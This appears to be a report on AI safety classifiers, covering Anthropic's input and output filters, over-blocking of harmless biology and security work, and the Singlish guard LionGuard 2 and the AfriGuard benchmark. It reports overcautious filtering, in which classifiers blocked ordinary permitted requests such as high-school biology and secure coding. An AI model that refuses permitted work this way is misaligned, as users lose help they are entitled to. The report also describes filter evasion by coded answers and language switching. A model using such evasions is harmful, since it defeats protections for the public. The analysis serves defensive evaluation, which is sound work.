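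Checking the answer as well as the question may be especially useful when the question contains unfamiliar words. Suppose a teenager asks, "What's the fastest way to unalive the boss on level 9?" An input filter that wasn't trained on the slang has to infer its meaning from the question alone. Claude's answer will probably describe how to dodge and when to attack, so a classifier that also checks the answer can tell that the question is about a game. It can detect coded harmful requests in the same way, because a useful answer to a disguised request for a weapon usually has to contain the instructions.

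Checking the answer can help catch harm more easily than it can help clear harmless users, because the classifier first judges the question alone. If it blocks the question, there is no answer that could show the question was harmless. People who use harmless slang benefit only if Anthropic makes this first check more lenient, which is less risky when a later check can still stop the answer. The fall in refusals from 0.073% to 0.038% is consistent with such a benefit, but the two systems guarded different Claude models, and nobody has tested them on slang or dialect.

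The answer may also be in code. Attackers got past the older output filter by having Claude reply in substitute words that made sense only to someone who had read the question. A classifier that reads both the question and the answer can interpret such a code, but it may still miss one that neither explains. Coded answers can also be less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this general kind to GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This resembles the trade-off between detection and comprehension in algospeak, except that here the code hampers the AI system.

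A more basic problem is that the answer reflects the AI system's interpretation of the user's message, which may be wrong. If a chatbot misread the incel term "roping", as Llama 3.3 did, it might give a suicidal user cheerful dating advice, and that reply would give the classifier a second reason to consider the exchange harmless. Misunderstanding is less dangerous when a user asks how to make a weapon, because a model that doesn't understand the request is unlikely to provide useful instructions.

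Most of the platforms in earlier sections cannot use this method directly, because a TikTok video or an Instagram post has no AI-written answer. A platform could restate each post in plain words with a language model and then classify both versions, but the restatement could contain the same mistakes.

### How new attacks change the filters

When attackers find a weakness, Anthropic can add examples of the method to the training data, revise the constitution or redesign the system. It combined the two filters because attackers had exploited the gap between them. Some weaknesses are outside the classifier, and retraining cannot fix them. During the 2025 test, a programming error let users see up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged an answer.

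The new examples get their labels from the written policy and not from self-training, so the classifier can learn from attacks that it missed.

Fixing a weakness in a classifier can also block more harmless users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for over two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier now blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. The weakness was fairly minor, since the method had exposed only routine defensive work and every other model that Anthropic tested could reproduce its most worrying result.

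Some of these wrong blocks are intentional. Anthropic blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Even a classifier that interpreted every word correctly would block requests inside the margin, so those users would benefit only if Anthropic narrowed it.

Fable 5's biology filter had an extremely wide safety margin. In a small outside test, seconds0 found that the model blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. This pattern fits the policy described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which was to block almost all biology at launch, and difficult vocabulary cannot explain it. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe permitted harmless uses in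 more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%.

### Wrong flags, appeals and trusted access

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. It is also a poor guide to how often the safeguards affect people in particular professions. SC Media reported complaints from security experts that the model refused to read a blog post or to "write secure code". Anthropic lists secure coding among the uses its filters are not intended to block.

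Later announcements report relative improvements, which are hard to interpret without a starting rate. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 6% or from 4% to 0.6%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity filters intervened about 60% less often per session in the company's coding tool. Part of this reduction came from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifier became at recognising harmless requests.

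Blocking a harmless request does less damage when the user still gets an answer. If the biology filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Its answers are adequate for most homework but may not be for drug design.

Users can object to a block only if they know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for hiding Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing advanced AI models, and agreed to make them visible. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advised developers to contact support about wrong blocks, keep a log of them and retry with another model. People have a stronger financial incentive to report attacks, which could earn them up to $35,000 in the tests of the 2026 classifiers. Anthropic is therefore likely to hear about missed attacks sooner than about harmless users who gave up after being blocked.

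The main remedy for affected professionals is trusted access, in which a company checks who its users are and then relaxes some filters for them. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In August 2026, Fable still blocked professional biology work, and Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants who could use its stronger models for it. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme for selected life-science institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

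Trusted access uses information about the speaker, as some proposals for reclaimed slurs do. But a job at a laboratory is easier to verify than membership of a community, and usually less dangerous to disclose. Trusted access still reduces participants' privacy, because Anthropic generally requires those in the cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data. It also does little for a student or an independent researcher without an institution, and people should not have to apply for permission to use their own dialect.

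Neither paper breaks down its errors by dialect, age or community, nor do Anthropic's posts about the biology and cybersecurity filters. Even with an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, the rate for a small group could be much higher.

Most slang probably causes few false positives, because a weapons filter is unlikely to react to talk about friends or music. Slang about medicines, drugs, fireworks or cleaning products is more likely to cause them. Anthropic could measure this by asking speakers of different dialects and age groups to reword harmless questions on these subjects. It already limits false positives on general chatbot conversations when it sets its thresholds, and it could set a similar limit for each group.

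## Safety classifiers for Singapore English and African languages

Limiting wrong flags for each community helps only if the classifier can learn how that community writes. Two projects collected data for this purpose. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, trained a small classifier on local forum posts. Researchers from several universities and Masakhane, a network for African language technology, built a safety dataset in ten African languages and used it to compare existing models.

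### Why Singlish confuses a filter

Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, mixes in words and grammar from Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and other Chinese languages such as Hokkien, often within one sentence. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example "chionging", which adds an English ending to a Chinese word for rushing. Other words look familiar but mean something else, such as "celery", which means "salary" in one post the paper quotes.

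One forum user mentioned "po chai pills" and added "ya loh, scare me sia. i always carry them for my travels". The pills are a herbal remedy for an upset stomach, and "ya loh" is a casual "yes". Meta's Llama 2 misidentified the pills as a sexual enhancement drug and "ya loh" as a mild profanity, so it labelled the post both sexual and toxic.

Another user wrote about a "ceca": "best to diam diam ah if not tio hoot by sinkies". This means that Indians should keep quiet or Singaporeans will beat them up. "Ceca" is a slur taken from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and a filter that links the word only to the agreement is unlikely to flag it. Foo and Khoo found that filters from OpenAI, Jigsaw and Meta mislabelled texts that depended on such words, but did better when a text contained an English insult such as "scum".

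The first version of LionGuard, a locally trained classifier, caught 81% of unsafe Singlish texts, compared with 56% for OpenAI's classifier. But 37% of LionGuard's flags were wrong, compared with 26% of OpenAI's. For every 100 unsafe texts, LionGuard wrongly flagged about 48 harmless ones and OpenAI's classifier about 20. LionGuard performed better on average across all thresholds, so a higher threshold would probably have removed many of these errors. At the threshold used, though, local training mainly helped catch more unsafe Singlish and did not reduce wrong flags on harmless Singlish.

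### Building LionGuard 2

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to LionGuard. Its training set has 26,207 texts. Posts from local forums make up 78%, another 8% are local posts that GPT-4o mini rewrote as questions to a chatbot, and the rest come from English collections.

Language models labelled the texts. To choose the models, the researchers had six people fluent in Singlish and six models label the same 50 examples. They then left out one person at a time and checked whether a model agreed with the other five people at least as well as the missing person did. If ρ_j is the share of examples on which the model did so when person j was left out, its overall score is

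ρ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ₆) / 6.

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored best, each agreeing with the human consensus with a kappa between 0.68 and 0.72. This is good agreement, but the formula counts ties in the model's favour, and 50 examples cannot test knowledge of many slang words. The three models labelled every text, and the researchers discarded those on which the models disagreed.

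For the first LionGuard, 95 Singapore residents labelled 11,997 texts, with three people labelling each text. All three agreed on whether a text was safe only 52.9% of the time, about as often as they would if each had flagged a random fifth of the texts. Foo and Khoo report that people and models gave the same answer 94.1% of the time when each group was unanimous, but this covers only 3,332 of the texts, presumably the easiest.

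LionGuard 2 itself is tiny. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and a classifier with 0.85 million parameters reads them. It gives one overall verdict and separate scores for six kinds of harm. Some kinds have two levels of severity, for which it estimates

p₁ = P(level 1 or worse) and p₂ = P(level 2), with p₂ ≤ p₁.

The classifier retrains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Llama Guard 3, a model thousands of times larger, took 16 hours to adapt on a specialised chip. In this pilot test it scored 82.1% on the team's own test, against 82.9% for the small classifier, and 89.8% against 85.8% on a separate Singlish test. (These scores are F1, here for finding unsafe texts.)

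The source of the training text mattered more than the size of the model. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English data alone. When the researchers added machine-translated Malay and Tamil texts to the Singlish data, F1 on a Tamil test fell from 50.9% to 23.1%. They suspect that the translation model softened or mistranslated insults.

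### LionGuard 2 against global guards

The main public test is RabakBench, which Chua and colleagues built from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2's F1 was 88.1% for Singlish, 87.8% for Chinese, 78.4% for Malay and 66.6% for Tamil. Native speakers also wrote 391 new test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

| Filter | F1, team's own test | F1, RabakBench Singlish | Accuracy, new Chinese cases | Accuracy, new Malay cases | Accuracy, new Tamil cases |
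|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 77.0% | 88.1% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 57.1% | 69.6% | 22.2% | 30.7% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54.7% | 64.0% | 53.8% | 39.8% | 36.1% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 53.8% | 66.0% | 81.2% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Google Model Armor | 36.8% | 62.5% | 59.8% | 65.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 26.5% | 60.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
| A filter that flags everything | Not known | 86.8% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 66.7% |

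The last row is not in the paper but follows from the share of unsafe texts in each test, which is 76.6% for RabakBench. Thian reports in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that, by GovTech's figures, F1 rose from 58.4% for the first LionGuard to 87% for the second, but a filter that flagged everything would also have scored about 87%. RabakBench is good evidence that global guards miss a lot of harmful Singlish, but almost no evidence that LionGuard 2 avoids flagging harmless Singlish.

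RabakBench also favours LionGuard 2 in other ways. The same three language models labelled both the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data, using the same categories. About a fifth of the Singlish texts came from a program that searched for mistakes by the first LionGuard and four global filters, so those filters were bound to do badly on them. The team's own test is probably more informative, because the researchers split their data by date. LionGuard 2 led by 20 points on that test, though the same three models labelled it too.

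LionGuard 2 did worse in an outside test. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tested it on chatbot replies in Southeast Asian languages. Its average F1 was 60.5%, with 69.3% for Malay and 48.8% for Tamil, and it flagged 34.4% of harmless replies. Their own guard, with 12 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 79.8% and flagged 26.5% of harmless replies. They had trained it on about 870,000 synthetic texts per language. When 32 native speakers checked samples of these texts, they judged 8.2% poor. LionGuard 2 was trained mostly on Singaporean forum posts, so this test was well outside its intended use.

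### Deployment and changing slang

GovTech offers LionGuard 2 to government services through a platform called AI Guardian, where it can check both users' messages and chatbots' replies. Tan and colleagues found that developers often want a single verdict, so the team kept LionGuard 2's overall score even though it sometimes contradicts the scores for specific kinds of harm. In 10% of RabakBench's Singlish texts, the overall score flagged the text but no specific kind of harm reached the threshold. Someone blocked in this way could not find out which rule they had broken.

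The classifier also depends on OpenAI's embedding model, and a change to that model could force GovTech to retrain the classifier. GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page lists later versions that use other embedding models. Version 2.1 uses Google's, and a Lite version uses an open model that a developer can store and keep unchanged.

Foo and Khoo acknowledge that a small dataset of slang may quickly become outdated. They propose changing the instructions given to the labelling models and labelling new text. LionGuard 2's instructions include a long Singlish glossary, so a new meaning is easy to add, and retraining takes two minutes. But someone must first notice the new usage and collect posts that contain it, and the labelling models may not recognise slang newer than their training data.

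There is little sign that GovTech has updated its LionGuard models regularly. The forum posts seem to date from 2020 to 2023. As of August 2026, GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection showed no changes to the released models since November 2025. Tan and colleagues planned a system to monitor performance and retrain, but gave no example of an update prompted by new slang. GovTech logs what people type into its public demonstration, but those people are probably testing the filter, so their messages may be a poor sample of how Singaporeans write to a government service.

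### AfriGuard's ten languages

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) worked on languages that have much less text online. They drew up ten categories of harm from companies' policies, an existing benchmark, African policy papers and meetings with two experts on AI governance in Africa. They used the language model Grok 3 to generate scenarios for each country and to write two safe and two unsafe requests in English for each scenario. Google's software translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the translations.

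One Swahili pair concerns fraud against refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The safe request is for instructions on registering a charity there, and the unsafe one is for a fundraising email that impersonates the UN refugee agency.

Three native speakers of each language judged each request, 30 speakers in all. The table also gives the approximate amount of text in each language in MADLAD, a large collection of web text.

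| Language | Speakers (millions) | Web text (MB) | Requests | All three agreed on safe or unsafe | Scenarios judged authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 57 | 509 | 1,980 | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Hausa | 77 | 630 | 1,964 | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Igbo | 31 | 251 | 1,964 | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Oromo | 37 | 88 | 1,980 | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Shona | 11 | 266 | 1,964 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Swahili | 71–106 | 2,400 | 1,962 | 99.0% | 100.0% |
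| Twi | 9 | 25 | 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Wolof | 5 | 5 | 1,975 | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| Yoruba | 46 | 239 | 1,964 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| isiZulu | 27 | 257 | 1,994 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Agreement among AfriGuard's annotators is far higher than among the Singaporean workers. The requests are easier to judge, and where agreement was low, the researchers asked annotators to review their answers. The data also contains little slang or mixed language, because a model wrote it in English first. AfriGuard therefore tests whether guards understand fairly formal writing in African languages, which is easier than understanding how teenagers in Lagos or Nairobi talk.

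Even on this test, nearly half of the guards had an average F1 of 53.1% or less across the ten languages. Random guessing would score about 50%, because this F1 averages the scores for safe and unsafe requests. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scored 53.1%, higher than the version three times its size. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the other guards more often flagged safe ones.

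General language models did much better. The best open model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6%. Most commercial models also scored well, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower than it did on the English versions.

Language is probably not the only reason that guards trail. AfriGuard labels requests for help getting past a paywall or lying convincingly as unsafe, and many guards' policies do not cover these. General models also did poorly at naming the kind of harm. Even the best scored below 60%, and every model did badly on ethical risks and threats to society as a whole.

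Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with only 270 million parameters, which outperformed ShieldGemma. Its training data gave it an advantage because it contained the same kind of machine-written requests as the test. Tasawong and colleagues warn that safe synthetic texts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands. They removed texts that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence. The Goma requests fit this pattern, so the small guard may partly have learned to recognise commands.

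### A local classifier or a better general model

The two projects' results may not conflict, though the projects seem to recommend opposite solutions. Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 only with other filters, not with general models given the same glossary. Such models supplied LionGuard 2's labels, so it largely reproduces their judgements at lower cost and is unlikely to be much more accurate than they are.

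LionGuard 2's main advantage is that it is cheaper to run than a general model, which has to process a long policy and glossary with every message. LionGuard 2 needs only one embedding and a very small calculation. Human labels can be inexpensive too. At the S$0.20 per judgement that Foo and Khoo paid, three people could label all 26,207 training texts for about S$15,700.

The provider of a general model pays for its updates, and a newer version may recognise newer slang. But the model may refuse to judge some content. Azime and colleagues used three commercial models to judge other models' answers. Claude Fable 5 gave no judgement for 12 of 350 safe requests in English (3%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (11%). Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a judgement for every safe request but failed to give one for 36% of the unsafe requests in African languages, compared with 5% in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost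 always gave a judgement. Before relying on a model, a platform would have to test how often it fails to give a judgement in each language.

A sensible compromise is to have a general model label text under rules that local people write and check, then train a small classifier on those labels for everyday use. This works best for a service that covers one country. LionGuard 2 can check every message to a Singaporean service, so it doesn't need a separate step to recognise the dialect, as the specialised classifier for African American English does. A global chatbot would need many such classifiers or one model that handles all the languages.

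### Local prejudice

Local rules can be unfair to some of the country's own people. LionGuard 2's instructions define hate by the traits that Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines protect. These do not include sexuality, so abuse of gay people counts as an insult rather than hate. The classifier should still flag it, but the insult category has no higher severity level, so a service that blocks only the worst hate speech might let it through.

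The instructions also classify harmless speech as a violation. Swearing about the hot weather counts as "not socially accepted", and factual sex education counts as unsuitable for minors. Singaporeans made these choices, but they repeat the mistake of the tweet datasets that labelled any profanity offensive.

The annotators may not represent everyone either. Of the workers who checked the first LionGuard's labels, 89% were Chinese and 3% were Indian, while Singapore's residents are about three-quarters Chinese and 9% Indian. Only about three of the workers belonged to the community that "ceca" insults. AfriGuard's annotators were native speakers, but the researchers recruited them through an African AI community and preferred people with training in linguistics or translation.

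Anyone can at least read LionGuard 2's rules, and another operator could change the sentence about sexuality, relabel the data and retrain the classifier. Tasawong and colleagues avoided building on existing guards partly because those guards' policies are opaque. But a gay Singaporean who uses a government chatbot cannot change the rule, so publishing it helps that person only if GovTech listens to objections.

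### Switching languages to evade a filter

If a filter is strong in one language, attackers have a reason to use another. Tan and colleagues show unsafe requests in Singaporean slang and abbreviations that got past both a chatbot and OpenAI's filter, but not LionGuard 2. LionGuard 2 is itself weak in Tamil. Its accuracy on the new Tamil cases implies that it missed at least 28 of the 72 harmful ones, so writing in Tamil is an obvious way to get around it.

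Treating a change of language as suspicious would punish most Singlish speakers, who mix languages out of habit. Better language coverage removes the attacker's advantage without punishing ordinary speakers. Training on naturally mixed posts seems to help. Adding random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to RabakBench lowered LionGuard 2's F1 by only 1.5 points, compared with 12 points for OpenAI's filter. However, random errors are easier to handle than wording that someone has tested against the filter.

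Switching languages can also make an attack less useful, because some chatbots give poor answers in languages they have little ability in. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to AfriGuard's requests scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in African languages and 74.1 in English. Azime and colleagues found many answers that avoided harm only because they were incoherent or incomplete, and warn against counting these as safe refusals. This accidental protection disappears as models improve. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers scored 86.2 in African languages, so an attacker who got past its safeguards in Hausa or Yoruba would probably receive a readable answer.
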